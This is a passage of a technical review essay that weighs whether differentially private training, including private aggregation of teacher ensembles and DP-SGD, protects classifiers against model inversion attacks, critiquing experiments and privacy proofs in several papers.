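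Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found a simpler fix. They returned to the old class term but set its target confidence slightly above one. For ten classes, the target is 1.045 for the chosen class and −0.005 for each of the others. No classifier can reach these targets, so a small push towards the class remains even at a confidence of one. They also made the search steps ten times larger. When they attacked an undefended network trained to recognise celebrities, a separate classifier recognised the target in 96.9% of the images, up from 82.3% with the standard attack. The increases were often far larger against networks with defences, which raises the question, discussed later, of what earlier tests of those defences had measured.

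*Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) inverts models with a newer kind of generator, a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. During training, a diffusion model outputs an estimate of the noise, so the attacker has no finished image to test against the classifier. The paper adds a second network that predicts the clean image at each step, and applies the class constraint to that prediction.

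Attacking a digit classifier requires little of this machinery, because an ordinary GAN can already draw convincing 28-by-28 digits. Smith and colleagues experiment only on faces, but the better search carries over to digits, and a fair test of a private student today should include it.

### What the attacks meet in a privately aggregated student

The weights of a student depend on three things: the public images, the noisy labels, and random choices such as the starting weights. For a one-layer student the formula for the templates makes this exact. Write u_i for the public images and ŷ_i for their noisy labels. Starting from zero weights, each template is

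w_k = η · Σ (1[ŷ_i = k] − f_k(u_i)) · u_i.

Every image in this sum is public, and the private images affect the result only by changing labels. If one private record flips a label from "7" to "1", one public image counts toward the template for "1" instead of the template for "7". MI-Face on this student therefore returns a blend of public images.

Papernot and colleagues trained deeper students that also learned from thousands of unlabelled digits, so the simple sum no longer holds, but the dependence is the same. An attacker who ran MI-Face on such a student would expect the same half-recognisable noise that the attack produces on other convolutional networks.

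An inversion network trained on the public digits would do better. Given the label "7", it would return something close to the average of the public digits that the student classifies as sevens. A generator trained against the classifier alone would recover rough shapes for the ten classes, which the student would also have learned from public handwriting.

The experimental design that Zhang and colleagues used for the generative attack doesn't carry over to private aggregation. Their generator had seen only 0 to 4, so they could attribute the shapes of 5 to 9 to the private data. Under private aggregation, if the public images contained no sevens, the teachers would have none to label, and the student would have little chance to learn what a seven looks like. If the public images do contain sevens, anyone who holds them can train a generator to draw sevens, and the student adds little beyond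 the name of the class.

Of these attacks, the warfarin method is probably the one that private aggregation weakens least. It depends on a broad link between attributes and outcome, and if the link is strong, every teacher learns it from its own portion of the data. The teachers then agree, so the noise rarely changes the result of their vote, and the student learns the link too. An attacker could use it to guess a patient's missing attribute whether or not that patient was in the data.

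At the other extreme, the AT&T face collection has seven training photographs of each person. If these were split among 250 teachers, at most seven teachers could learn to recognise any one person. Seven votes would be too few to stand out from noise with a standard deviation of 40, and they fall far short of the threshold of 200 that the 2018 mechanism used on MNIST. The student would never learn that person's label, so the attacker would have no class to invert.

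## View one: private training defeats inversion

People who design private student models tend to think that inversion attacks can recover little from them. The student never sees a private record, so an attacker who inspects its internals can recover only information that was in the noisy labels. Papernot and colleagues, who gave the argument its usual form, thought it would persuade experts and non-experts alike.

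They also warned against trusting the intuition, because a single record can sometimes greatly change a model trained on a large dataset. Their claim rests on the differential privacy proof, and they ran no inversion attack. An earlier test supported the general idea. In their 2014 warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues found that a private dosing formula with a small enough privacy budget stopped their attack from inferring patients' genes, but in simulated trials the noisy doses raised the risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

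The evidence for images comes mainly from three studies in which researchers attacked their own private MNIST classifiers and recovered nothing recognisable. None of these classifiers was the kind of student that Papernot and colleagues describe, which learns from real public digits. In all three studies, the attack may have failed more because of what the classifier's training inputs looked like than because of the noise.

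### A classifier that never sees images

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Data Generative Models*, first trained a one-layer network on the MNIST training images with no protection. They chose one layer because other researchers had suggested that Fredrikson's confidence-based attack (MI-Face) might not work on convolutional networks. The attack, aimed at the digit 0, nearly recovered it.

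The DP-AuGM defence uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code.

1. The owner trains the autoencoder on the private images with DP-SGD.
2. The owner publishes the encoder and discards the decoder.
3. Someone who holds a few thousand public images runs them through the encoder and trains a classifier on the resulting codes.
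4. Any new image goes through the encoder before the classifier sees it.

The layer sizes in the paper's appendix imply that each 784-pixel MNIST image becomes a code of 256 numbers. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a classifier trained on the codes reached 95% accuracy, compared with 89% for one trained on the public images alone. The researchers then repeated the attack on a one-layer network trained on codes with the same budget, and concluded that nothing could be learned from the result.

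That network takes a code as its input, so MI-Face can only return a code. Displayed as an image, a code for 0 would probably look like static even if the attack had recovered it perfectly. The attacker also has the published encoder, which allows two better attacks. One searches over images, passing each candidate through the encoder and then the classifier, and following the gradient back through both. The other runs public digits through the encoder and trains a new decoder on the pairs, much as Yang and colleagues trained their inversion network. Chen and colleagues do not describe trying either. Both might fail, since the encoder and classifier together make a deeper network and MI-Face does badly on deep networks, but the cause would then be depth rather than private training.

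The second model in the same study, DP-VaeGM, also supports this view. It consists of ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. A variational autoencoder can produce new images from random numbers, so the owner trains all ten with DP-SGD and then generates as many digits as a classifier needs for training. With ε above 1, these classifiers always scored more than 92%.

Both models stopped membership inference. The researchers scored this attack by how far its precision exceeded the 50% expected from guessing, with 0 meaning no better than guessing and 1 meaning perfect precision. On an unprotected network trained on 1,000 images, the score ranged from 0 to 0.6 depending on the digit. At ε = 1, it fell to 0 for every digit with either model.

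DP-VaeGM, however, was "not robust enough" against inversion. The researchers attributed this to its generated images, which look like digits, so an attacker who recovers a typical training input recovers a digit. DP-AuGM's codes differ greatly from the original images, so an attacker can recover at most a code. They conjectured that distorting the training data is what defeats inversion, while differential privacy protects against membership inference.

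In the study most often read as a success for private training, only one of the two privately trained models resisted inversion. The researchers' summary table also rates both DP-SGD and the 2018 version of private aggregation as not robust to inversion. They describe no attack on a student trained by that version, so its rating presumably follows from their conjecture, since a privately aggregated student trains on real images that look like digits.

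### Teachers that label synthetic images

The closest test to private aggregation itself is in *Learning Privacy-Preserving Student Networks via Discriminative-Generative Distillation* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2023). Its method keeps the teachers and the noisy votes but is meant to work without public images. For MNIST, the method has four steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on all 60,000 private images, with no noise. It reaches 99.2% accuracy. Also train 250 teachers on separate parts of the data.
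2. Train a generator against the ordinary classifier, using the data-free technique that Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one above) published in 2019. Draw 60,000 synthetic images from it.
3. Send a few of the synthetic images to the teachers, who vote on labels with Laplace noise of spread 40.
4. Train the student on those labels, and use the remaining synthetic images without labels. A variational autoencoder makes slightly altered copies of each one, and the training penalises the student if it responds differently to the copies.

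With 1,300 labels at a stated ε of 10, the student reached 97.4%, while the best of six rival methods at that budget reached 80.9%. With only 27 labels at ε = 1, the student fell to 73.6%.

The researchers attacked the 97.4% student with a data-free generator trained against it, MI-Face, and the inversion network of Yang and colleagues. They judged that the recovered images were very different from the originals and that a person could hardly tell which digits they represented. They wrote that they could "safely claim" effective protection.

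They judged the images by eye. They reported no recognition rate from human workers or a separate classifier, and they didn't show the attacks on an unprotected classifier. That comparison matters because two of the three attacks tend to give unreadable images even without private training. MI-Face mostly returns noise from convolutional networks. The teachers in this study are small convolutional networks, and the student probably is too.

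For the data-free generator, the paper contains the missing comparison. The second step of the method runs the same attack on a classifier with no privacy protection, and Ge and colleagues describe the resulting images as hardly identifiable by a person. They present this as a strength of their synthetic data. But if the attack produces hardly identifiable images from an unprotected classifier, getting such images from the private student is no evidence that the private training worked.

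The inversion network's output depends heavily on which images the attacker trains it on, and the account of the experiment does not specify them.

Ge and colleagues used the same attack in a smaller experiment. They trained three two-class classifiers using only the 0s and 1s from MNIST, one with their own method and the others with two rival methods, GS-WGAN and DataLens. GS-WGAN trains an image generator privately by adding noise only to the signal the generator receives from its discriminator. DataLens trains a generator from the compressed, noisy gradients of many teachers. In both cases, the classifier then learns from the generator's images. When applied to the two rival classifiers, the inversion network recovered digits that people could tell apart. It recovered nothing readable from the classifier trained with Ge and colleagues' method.

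This experiment at least has a comparison, and it shows that the attack can succeed on some private classifiers, but it is still a poor measure of privacy. GS-WGAN and DataLens both come with differential privacy guarantees, and recovering a readable 0 does not mean that either guarantee failed. Both methods aim to generate images that resemble the private data, so it is unsurprising that an attack can recover readable digits from a classifier trained on those images.

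The accuracy figures support this reading. On the full ten-digit task at ε = 10, the two rival models reached 80.0% and 80.7% accuracy, while Ge and colleagues' student reached 97.4%. If recovered images showed how much a classifier had learned from the private data, the more accurate classifier should have produced better images. The results fit the 2018 conjecture better, since readable training images gave readable attack results.

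### What the stated budget leaves out

A more serious problem, which would remain even if the attacks had been stronger, is that the ε of 10 does not include any privacy loss from the generator. Ge and colleagues count only the privacy loss from the noisy votes, plus 0.01 for the noise that the variational autoencoder adds when it makes altered copies.

The generator learned from a classifier trained without noise on all 60,000 private images. Changing one of those images would slightly change the classifier, which would change the generator and potentially every synthetic image that the student trains on. No step adds noise. The post-processing theorem doesn't help, because it applies only to computations on outputs that are already private, and the classifier is not private.

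The proof for the 0.01 doesn't fill the gap either. It shows that if two sets of synthetic images differ in a single image, their altered copies would look much the same. But a guarantee for the private images has to hold when one of them changes, and that could change all the synthetic ones.

Ge and colleagues defend this step differently, arguing that the synthetic images are so hard to recognise that they would reveal nothing even if an attacker obtained them. It may well be difficult to extract a private digit from them, but an ε guarantee must cover every possible attack, including one that runs calculations on the images without looking at them. The student therefore has no proven ε, at 10 or any other value. An owner could restore the guarantee by using public images, as Papernot and colleagues did, or by training the generator privately and adding its ε to the total.

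### One teacher and a noisy correction

Three of the same researchers took the second route in *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Their method is for an owner who wants a private copy of a finished classifier but no longer has its training data. They call the original a teacher and the copy a student, but there is only one teacher and no vote, so this is not private aggregation.

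Training repeats the following steps.

1. A generator turns random numbers into a batch of 256 images.
2. The teacher and the student both classify each image. The difference between them gives a correction, a list of ten numbers for how the student's outputs should move to agree with the teacher's.
3. The algorithm keeps the three largest numbers in the correction, scales the list to a fixed length β, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σβ.
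4. The student learns to match its own outputs after the noisy correction.
5. The generator learns from the student, by the same kind of scoring that the data-free technique uses.

The last step improves on the 2023 method. The generator now learns only from the student, which has learned only from noisy corrections, so the generator's images count as post-processing. Liu and colleagues also tried training the generator against the teacher, which raised the student's accuracy on MNIST from 95.85% to 97.93%. They acknowledge that a generator trained this way has no differential privacy guarantee, but maintain that the student still has one. That seems doubtful, since the student would be learning from the unprotected generator's images.

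The researchers also built a version that protects only labels. It replaces the noisy correction with randomised response, a survey technique in which respondents sometimes answer at random. At ε = 1 with ten classes, the basic form reports the teacher's true label 23% of the time and each of the other nine about 8.5% of the time. The student's own guesses then narrow the choice of labels.

On MNIST at ε = 1, the main version reached 96.03% and the label version 97.62%. The paper's comparison table lists 88.2% for the 2023 method at this budget, but that is Ge and colleagues' result for clothing images at ε = 10. Their MNIST result, 73.6%, appears in the clothing column.

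Liu and colleagues used the generative attack of Zhang and colleagues, the strongest in the three studies. Zhang and colleagues had found that differential privacy does little against it, and the 2026 paper presents its result as a counterexample. Liu and colleagues attacked four students at ε = 1: their own two versions, DataLens, and ALIBI, a method that protects labels. The images recovered from their own two students had the lowest Inception scores.

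An Inception score measures whether a set of images is clear and varied, according to a separate classifier:

IS = exp( average over images x of KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) ).

Here p(y | x) is the list of class probabilities that the classifier gives to one image, p(y) is the average of those lists over all the images, and KL measures how far apart the two are. If the classifier is certain about each image and the images cover all the classes evenly, the score equals the number of classes, or 10 for a digit classifier. If the classifier gives every image the same probabilities, the score is 1, its minimum.

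Liu and colleagues report the score minus 1, multiplied by a million, so a value of 100 means a score of 1.0001. This scale is useful only if every score is almost exactly 1, including those for the two rival methods. Either the attack failed on all four students, or the scoring classifier could not classify what the attack recovered. Either way, a difference of some millionths between scores is very weak evidence of which student is more private.

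The score would be the wrong measure even if the values were higher, because it does not measure how closely the recovered images match the private ones. A thousand perfect copies of one training image would score 1, while varied generic digits that match no training image would score close to 10. Liu and colleagues conclude from the low scores that an attacker would find it harder to tell whether a given image was in the training data, but the experiment did not test this kind of attack, which is called membership inference.

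The result for the label version also weakens the claim that privacy stopped the attack. Its guarantee doesn't cover the images, yet it too scored lower than the rivals. Liu and colleagues noticed that its synthetic images were noisy anyway, and suggested that the data-free approach probably protects images by itself. This is close to what the 2018 study conjectured, and it would explain the attack results even if ε had no effect.

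### A bound that should cancel

The 2026 paper does offer a proof for its main version, but the proof doesn't match the algorithm. The cost of an answer with Gaussian noise, in concentrated differential privacy, is

ρ = S² / (2s²),

where S is the most that the answer can change and s is the standard deviation of the noise. The algorithm scales each correction to length β, so the largest possible change is 2β, from one direction to its opposite. The noise has standard deviation σβ. Therefore

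ρ = (2β)² / (2σ²β²) = 2/σ².

Making the bound β smaller shrinks the correction and the noise by the same factor, so the noise hides the correction exactly as well as before.

In the theorem that Liu and colleagues state, β does not cancel. Their budget is proportional to β²/σ², so it looks very small when β is small. The error is in the proof in Appendix B, which uses noise with variance σ², although the algorithm and the convergence analysis in Appendix C both use σ²β². The proof also takes the largest change to be 2β√c, where c is the number of classes. This overstates ρ by a factor of c, which is conservative but far too small to make up for the missing β².

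The paper's settings show the size of the gap. It uses σ = 100, batches of 256 images and 200 iterations, or 51,200 corrections in all. β is 0.005 for budgets between 1 and 10 and 0.001 for budgets below 1, but the paper doesn't specify it for a budget of exactly 1. The proof counts the privacy loss of each correction separately, and the same method gives these totals at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Calculation | Total ε |
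|---|---|
| The theorem as printed | about 0.26 |
| Noise as in the algorithm, largest change 2β | about 31 |
| Noise as in the algorithm, largest change 2β√c | about 170 |

The theorem would hold if the experiments had used noise with standard deviation σ. But each number in a correction would then have carried noise of about 100, roughly 20,000 times the length of the whole correction (0.005). The student could not have learned from such corrections.

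Other work treats the cancellation as standard. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which Liu and colleagues cite for their convergence analysis, studies the same kind of scaling in DP-SGD. It shows that any fixed bound is equivalent to a bound of 1, and that ε depends only on the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps. It therefore removes the bound from the algorithm.

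The mismatch goes back to an earlier version of the method. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Conversion via Differentially Private Data-Free Distillation*, also scaled the noise with the bound and kept the squared bound in the privacy budget. They wrote that a smaller bound uses less of the budget on each query, and found that it produced better students by allowing more training at the same ε. If the bound has no effect on the privacy loss, each additional round of training raised the true ε while the reported ε stayed the same.

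Better arithmetic could not bring the budget down to 1, because the proof assumes that changing one private record might change the teacher's answers in any way. It must therefore cover replacing the teacher with one that shuffles the names of the digits, for example by calling every 7 a "1" and every 1 a "4". There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to assign ten names to ten digits.

Let p be the chance that training produces a student that agrees with its teacher on 96% of digits. The method treats all ten names alike, so p is the same for every shuffled teacher. Now train a student from the true teacher. By the definition of differential privacy, the chance that it happens to agree with any particular shuffled teacher is at least (p − δ)/e^ε. A student cannot agree with two different shufflings at once, because they would disagree on at least two digits, about a fifth of the images.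 So the chances for all the shufflings add up to at most 1:

10! · (p − δ)/e^ε ≤ 1.

At ε = 1 this puts p at about one in 90,000, and at ε = 10 it is only 0.6%. Training works reliably only if ε is at least 15. Liu and colleagues' students do work, scoring 96.03% and 97.85%, so the budgets of 1 and 10 cannot be both correct and defined as they are in the proof.

None of this shows that the students leak private images. One digit out of 60,000 would barely change a real teacher, and probably has a tiny effect on the student. But a guarantee needs a proven limit on that effect, and with a single teacher the proof has to assume the worst case. Private aggregation avoids this problem because most of the 250 teachers would have to change to swap the digits' labels. A student can therefore learn the labels from the teachers' agreement while ε stays small.

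## View two: private training does little against inversion

Inversion attacks recover patterns that many records share, and differential privacy does not hide those patterns. People who take this view expect inversion to work on privately trained models, except where the noise has made them inaccurate.

### Private warfarin formulas

Fredrikson and colleagues tested two private versions of their warfarin formula in 2014. One adds Laplace noise to the function that the regression minimises, then minimises the noisy function. The other fits an ordinary regression to synthetic patient data, which a private algorithm generates from the real data. The researchers built 100 private models at each of five ε values (0.25, 1, 5, 20 and 100). They tried to guess the genes of the 2,644 patients in the training data and of 853 others.

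When ε was 1 or less, the noisy regression kept the attacker from predicting the VKORC1 gene accurately, and the attacker did no better on patients in the training data than on the rest. At larger values of ε the protection weakened quickly, and accuracy rose back to as much as 58%.

The synthetic table leaked more. An attacker who has it can skip the formula and count how often each variant appears among the rows that resemble the target. This beat chance on VKORC1 at every privacy budget, even 0.25, and reached nearly 63% accuracy at best, about as good as a model trained on the real patients' data to predict the gene directly.

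The researchers also simulated a 90-day trial to see how the noise would affect patients. Virtual patients started on the standard dose of 10 mg a day, a dose from the ordinary formula, or a dose from a private formula. The formulas affected only the first week. After that, the same rules adjusted everyone's dose based on simulated blood tests.

Even so, at ε of 5 or less the private formulas raised the risk of stroke, bleeding and death by up to 26% over the fixed dose, though the increase in bleeding with the synthetic table was not significant above ε = 1. The formulas helped patients only at ε of 20 or more, where the attack worked. The fixed dose reveals nothing about anyone's genes, so a hospital that insisted on a small ε would have done better to publish no formula. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest that where privacy and usefulness conflict, strictly controlling who can see the model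 may be best.

The privacy budget ε that stops the attack depends on the size of the study. The regression minimises a sum over patients, which grows with their number, while the noise for a given ε stays the same. With 100 times as many patients, ε = 1 would disturb the formula about as much as ε = 100 did here. Patients would get good doses and a strong formal guarantee, but an attacker could presumably guess VKORC1 about as well as from the unprotected formula, because a good dosing formula has to contain the real link between gene and dose.

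### A theorem linking prediction to inversion

Zhang and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. They split an input into a sensitive part x_s, which the attacker wants, and a part x_n that the attacker may already know. For a person in a blurred photograph, x_s is the sharp face and x_n is the blurred one. The predictive power of the sensitive part, for a model f and a label y, is

U_f(x_n, y) = E[ log p_f(y | x_s, x_n) − log p_f(y | x_n) ].

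Here p_f is the probability the model gives to the label, and the average is over the values of x_s that occur with that label. U_f is large when access to the sensitive part makes the model much more confident in the correct label.

The attacker combines the model with prior knowledge by Bayes' rule, much as in the warfarin attack:

p_f(x_s | y, x_n) ∝ p_f(y | x_s, x_n) · p(x_s | x_n).

The theorem compares two models. If one has at least as much predictive power as the other for every label, then the attacker's distribution for x_s from that model is at least as close to the true one. KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, defines "close". The proof is short. Substituting the attacker's rule into the divergence gives

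distance from the truth = K − U_f,

where K is the distance between the true distribution and the attacker's prior. K doesn't depend on the model, so whatever a model gains in predictive power the attacker gains in accuracy.

In a made-up example with one hidden feature, a classifier sorts equal numbers of ones and sevens, and its only input is whether the image has a bar across the top. Suppose 90% of the sevens and 10% of the ones have a bar. The attacker knows that half of all the images have a bar and wants to know what percentage of the sevens do.

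| Model | Probability of "7" with a bar | Probability of "7" without | Accuracy | Attacker's estimate for sevens | U_f | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% | 90% | 0.37 | 0 |
| Hesitant | 0.70 | 0.30 | 90% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 99% | 0.22 | 0.14 |

All three models label every image the same way, so they have the same accuracy but different predictive power. The theorem is therefore about the quality of the probabilities, which accuracy measures only roughly. An attacker who wants a single picture of a seven would get a bar from any of the three models. Noise in training might turn the first model into the second, which would be protection by the theorem's measure, but the attacker would get the same picture.

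The theorem also assumes a strong attacker who has a good estimate of p(x_s | x_n) and can apply Bayes' rule exactly over all possible images. Real attacks search with gradients and can get stuck. The "truth" in the theorem is the distribution of the whole class. An earlier theory had tied inversion risk to overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacker's goal. In the earlier theory, the attacker already knows the general distribution and wants the attribute that belongs to a particular training set.

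The theorem implies that noise added in private training can hinder an ideal attacker only by making the model's predictions worse, although it is not stated in terms of differential privacy. The researchers checked the link between predictive power and inversion by changing the number of training images per class and by adding two common training aids, dropout and batch normalisation. In general, the networks that predicted better were easier to invert.

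### Private digit classifiers

Zhang and colleagues then attacked classifiers that they had trained with DP-SGD, not students trained by private aggregation. They used MNIST because they had found it hard to train a useful face recogniser with a privacy guarantee.

The private data were the digits 0 to 4, and the attacker's generator learned from the digits 5 to 9. This reverses the split in the paper's other MNIST test, where the attack reached 80% against a classifier with no privacy protection. The target was a fully connected network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. Each version trained for 40 passes through the data in batches of 256, with gradients clipped to a norm of 1.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

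| ε | Noise, as a multiple of the clipping length | Learning rate | Most that one image can change a probability (ignoring δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0 | 0.1 | no limit |
| 9.89 | 0.694 | 0.1 | about 19,700 times |
| 4.94 | 0.92 | 0.1 | about 140 times |
| 0.98 | 3 | 0.1 | 2.7 times |
| 0.10 | 28 | 0.01 | 1.1 times |

A rough calculation from these settings, assuming about 30,000 private images, gives nearly the same ε for the two noisiest models, so the guarantees look sound.

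The researchers plotted the accuracy of the models and the attacks but did not print the numbers. They report that at every privacy budget, including ε = 0.1, the attack did better than a baseline that used only public images. Changing the budget made little difference, and the attack did better at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 1. They suggest that a model that can learn less about individual images may learn more about the general features of a class, which the attack needs.

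That last result seems to conflict with the paper's theorem. The model at ε = 0.1 trained with nine times as much noise as the one at ε = 1, so it should have predicted worse and been harder to invert. Its learning rate was also ten times smaller, and the reported averages cover different images and starting points for the attack, but not repeated trainings of the model. The improvement could therefore come from the learning rate or from chance.

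Besides the model, the attacker had each of 640 private images with its centre blocked out, and had to fill in the gap. The attack succeeded if a separate classifier then recognised the right digit. The baseline was trained only on the digits 5 to 9, so it had no complete examples of 0 to 4 to learn from. Any classifier trained to recognise those digits should help an attacker beat the baseline.

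The experiment is good evidence that a class's appearance survives DP-SGD at small privacy budgets, as this view predicts. It doesn't show that the attack recovered anything specific to the 640 images, and the guarantee at ε = 0.1 nearly rules that out. If the attack named an image's digit correctly 60% of the time, it would still do so at least 54% of the time with that image left out of the training data.

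### An attacker who takes part in training

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz reached a similar conclusion in *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017), in a setting that gives the attacker much more power. In collaborative learning, several people train one model without pooling their data. Each trains a local copy on their own records and uploads some of the changes to a server, which shares them with everyone. An earlier design added noise to the uploads for differential privacy.

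The attacker poses as an ordinary participant. Suppose a victim holds images of 3s, which the attacker has never seen.

1. The attacker downloads the current shared model.
2. The attacker trains a generator to produce images that this model labels "3".
3. The attacker gives those fakes a made-up label, trains on them, and uploads the result.
4. The victim's next round of training now has to separate real 3s from the fakes, so the shared model picks up finer details of the victim's 3s. The attacker's generator improves, and the cycle repeats.

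In the MNIST tests, the victim held images of the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker held 5 to 9. The generator began to produce good images once the shared model reached about 80% accuracy. An attacker who only watched the model change, without using the fakes, still recovered digits, but they were blurrier. In another test, 40 participants each held photographs of one face, and an attacker with no data of their own recovered a victim's face even when the participants added noise for differential privacy.

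The researchers acknowledge that the privacy in these tests was very weak. They assigned a privacy budget (ε) of 10 or 100 to each uploaded parameter. The digit network has about 106,000 parameters, so uploading all of them at 10 each gives a total ε of about a million per pass through the data. When the researchers cut the budget to 0.01 per parameter, still about 1,000 per pass, the shared model learned nothing and the attack failed. They argue that the accounting in DP-SGD could bring ε down to single digits and that the attack would still work as long as the model was learning, but they report no test of this.

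A person who downloads a finished student can't watch the model change during training or plant fakes that force it to learn more detail, as an insider can. Hitaj and colleagues ran MI-Face on a finished convolutional digit classifier that had no privacy protection, and got no clear digits.

Their explanation of why record-level privacy fails applies more widely, though. In the face test, all the information the attacker wanted came from one person's photographs. The AT&T collection has ten photographs per person, so a guarantee of ε for one photograph weakens to 10ε for all ten. Hitaj and colleagues say that a guarantee covering all of a user's records at once would stop their attack, but they did not know how to build a practical system that provides it.

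*Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*, a 2025 survey, describes schemes that go further and protect whole classes or subclasses, and reports that one of them balances protection with accuracy. But taken literally, a small ε for an entire class rules out a useful digit classifier. The model would have to come out nearly the same whether or not the training data contained any sevens, so it could not reliably recognise a seven.

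### Current attacks on DP-SGD models

Researchers have not settled on either view. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes DP-SGD as the dominant training-time defence against inversion and warns that it reduces accuracy, while the 2025 survey repeats the finding of Zhang and colleagues that record-level privacy protects poorly against inversion. Liu and colleagues report the opposite for their own private digit students, but their evidence is weak, as the previous section explained.

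The most recent measurements come from *Robust Privacy* (2026), which tested DP-SGD on a classifier of 1,000 celebrities' faces. The attack sees only the predicted label, which *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) ranks as the least informative kind of access. It submits slightly altered copies of a synthetic face, checks which alterations change the label, and uses the results to adjust the face towards the target. The test covered 100 of the 1,000 people and used a separate classifier to check whether each recovered face showed the right person.

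The comparison includes two defences that change the service's answers but not the training. With randomised response, the service sometimes returns a wrong label on purpose. With smoothing, which the paper proposes, the service adds noise to many copies of each image and returns the most common label.

| Defence | Model accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
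| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Randomised response | 95.4% | 71% |
| Smoothing | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, more noise | 95.0% | 17% |

DP-SGD cut the attack's success from 73% to 44% while accuracy fell by less than three points. But that model's ε was about 115 million, and even the noisiest DP-SGD model had an ε above three million. The researchers acknowledge that budgets this large give no meaningful privacy guarantee, so the drop must come from something else that changed in training. One candidate is the architecture. DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each example, so the researchers replaced the network's batch normalisation layers, which mix examples together, with another kind.

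The researchers chose such large budgets because a small ε can ruin a model of this size, which they say is a recurring problem in the literature. They argue that DP-SGD doesn't limit the information the attack uses. It limits how much a model retains about each training record, but the attack uses how the answers change as the input changes, and any useful classifier must give different answers to different inputs.

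These results probably underestimate what an attacker could do, since a label-only attack ignores most of the information a model reveals. Smith and colleagues found that simple changes to a white-box attack multiplied its success on defended face models by 1.16 to 6.59, but none of the 13 kinds of model they tested was trained with differential privacy. Apparently nobody has yet published a strong, adaptive attack on a face classifier trained with a small ε, partly because hardly any useful classifiers of this kind exist.

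### Separating privacy from a worse model

One objection is that these attacks weaken as the noise increases. The warfarin attack stopped working at an ε of 1, and the face attack succeeded only 17% of the time when the model's accuracy was 61.7%. An owner who wants to prevent inversion might not care why it failed.

If private training weakens an attack only by making the model worse, an owner could do the same without differential privacy, by training on less data or stopping early. The warfarin study tested what privacy adds by comparing the attack on patients in the training data with the same attack on patients outside it. Without privacy, the attack beat guessing by about 22 points on VKORC1, but it was only about four points more accurate for patients in the training data than for the others. The noisy regression removed that gap at ε of 1 or less, as the guarantee implies. The rest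 of the advantage shrank because the noise made the formula worse at capturing the general link between gene and dose.

None of these studies cleanly compared a private model with an unprotected one of the same accuracy. The closest comparison is in the face test, where randomised response lowered accuracy but reduced attack success by only two points. This is weak evidence about training noise, because randomised response leaves the underlying model unchanged.

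A classifier's accuracy doesn't fully determine how vulnerable it is to inversion. Smith and colleagues attacked a face classifier trained with MID, a defence that discourages a network from depending too heavily on the details of its input. The defended classifier was slightly more accurate than the undefended one (95.0% against 94.3%), yet their strongest attack recovered 59.0% of the identities from it, against 96.9% from the undefended one. Hitaj and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they write that "either the learning machine learns successfully, or data is kept private".

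This does not contradict the theorem, which describes an ideal attacker. An attacker who could test every plausible face might do as well against the MID network as against the undefended one. The real attack has to follow the network's gradients, and MID makes those harder to use. The standard attack had recovered only 39.1% from the same MID network, so part of the apparent protection was a weakness of the attack. DP-SGD may interfere with gradients in a similar way, which would fit the 44% in the face test. If so, the benefit comes from the clipping and noise, whatever the value of ε, and a better attack could remove some of it.

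The trade-off is worse when training data is scarce. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) examined attacks that recover single training records from models trained on few examples. Even against a deliberately weak attacker, DP-SGD needed so much noise to prevent recovery that the models lost much of their usefulness.

### A student that saw only public images

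The theorem does not depend on how a model was trained, so it applies to a privately aggregated student as it does to any classifier. If inversion fails mainly when noise makes a model worse, private aggregation should offer less of this accidental protection than DP-SGD. The MNIST students reached about 98% accuracy at an ε near 2, where DP-SGD reached 95%. The student is also trained without gradient clipping or noise, so it would lack whatever made the DP-SGD face classifier harder to attack at an ε of 115 million.

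But the theorem measures how close the attacker gets to the true appearance of a class, wherever the attacker's information came from. In the DP-SGD experiment, the classifier learned the shapes of 0 to 4 from private images, so the attack's success on those shapes reveals something about the private data. A student, however, learns its shapes from public images, which the attacker may already have.

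The insider attack doesn't carry over to private aggregation either. Even if a different hospital trained each of the 250 teachers, a dishonest hospital could change only one vote per query and would never see the other teachers.

The student still learns the link between inputs and labels from the private data, which matters most when the labels are not common knowledge. An inverted image of a handwritten seven reveals little, because everyone knows what a seven looks like. But suppose hospitals train teachers to predict from a scan whether a patient will respond to a drug, and the teachers label public scans for a student. An attacker could train a generator on the same public scans and search it for the image that the student most confidently labels "will respond". The anatomy in that image would come from public data, but the features that mark a responder could have come only from the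 private records. Like the link between gene and dose, a strong pattern would survive the noisy vote, so the attacker could recover it from the student even at a small ε. They could then use it to predict the drug response of anyone whose scan they held.

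## View three: inverting a class does not breach anyone's privacy

People who take the third view accept that inversion attacks work, but not that they breach anyone's privacy, because the attacker learns a fact about patients in general. An attacker who learned from a student which scans go with a drug response could guess the response even of a stranger whose scan no hospital ever held. On this view, the people whose records trained the teachers are no worse off than everyone else.

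### Facts about a population

Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, argued along these lines in a 2016 blog post, "Statistical inference considered harmful". *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) credits him with the observation that this kind of "breach" may be impossible to prevent when a model is based on statistical facts about a population. In the paper's example, a model reveals a strong correlation between people's visible traits and a genetic predisposition to a disease. Anyone can then look at a person and infer something about their genome, even if the model's creator has never heard of that person. The creator can't prevent this, because a model that predicts well for new people has to contain the correlation.

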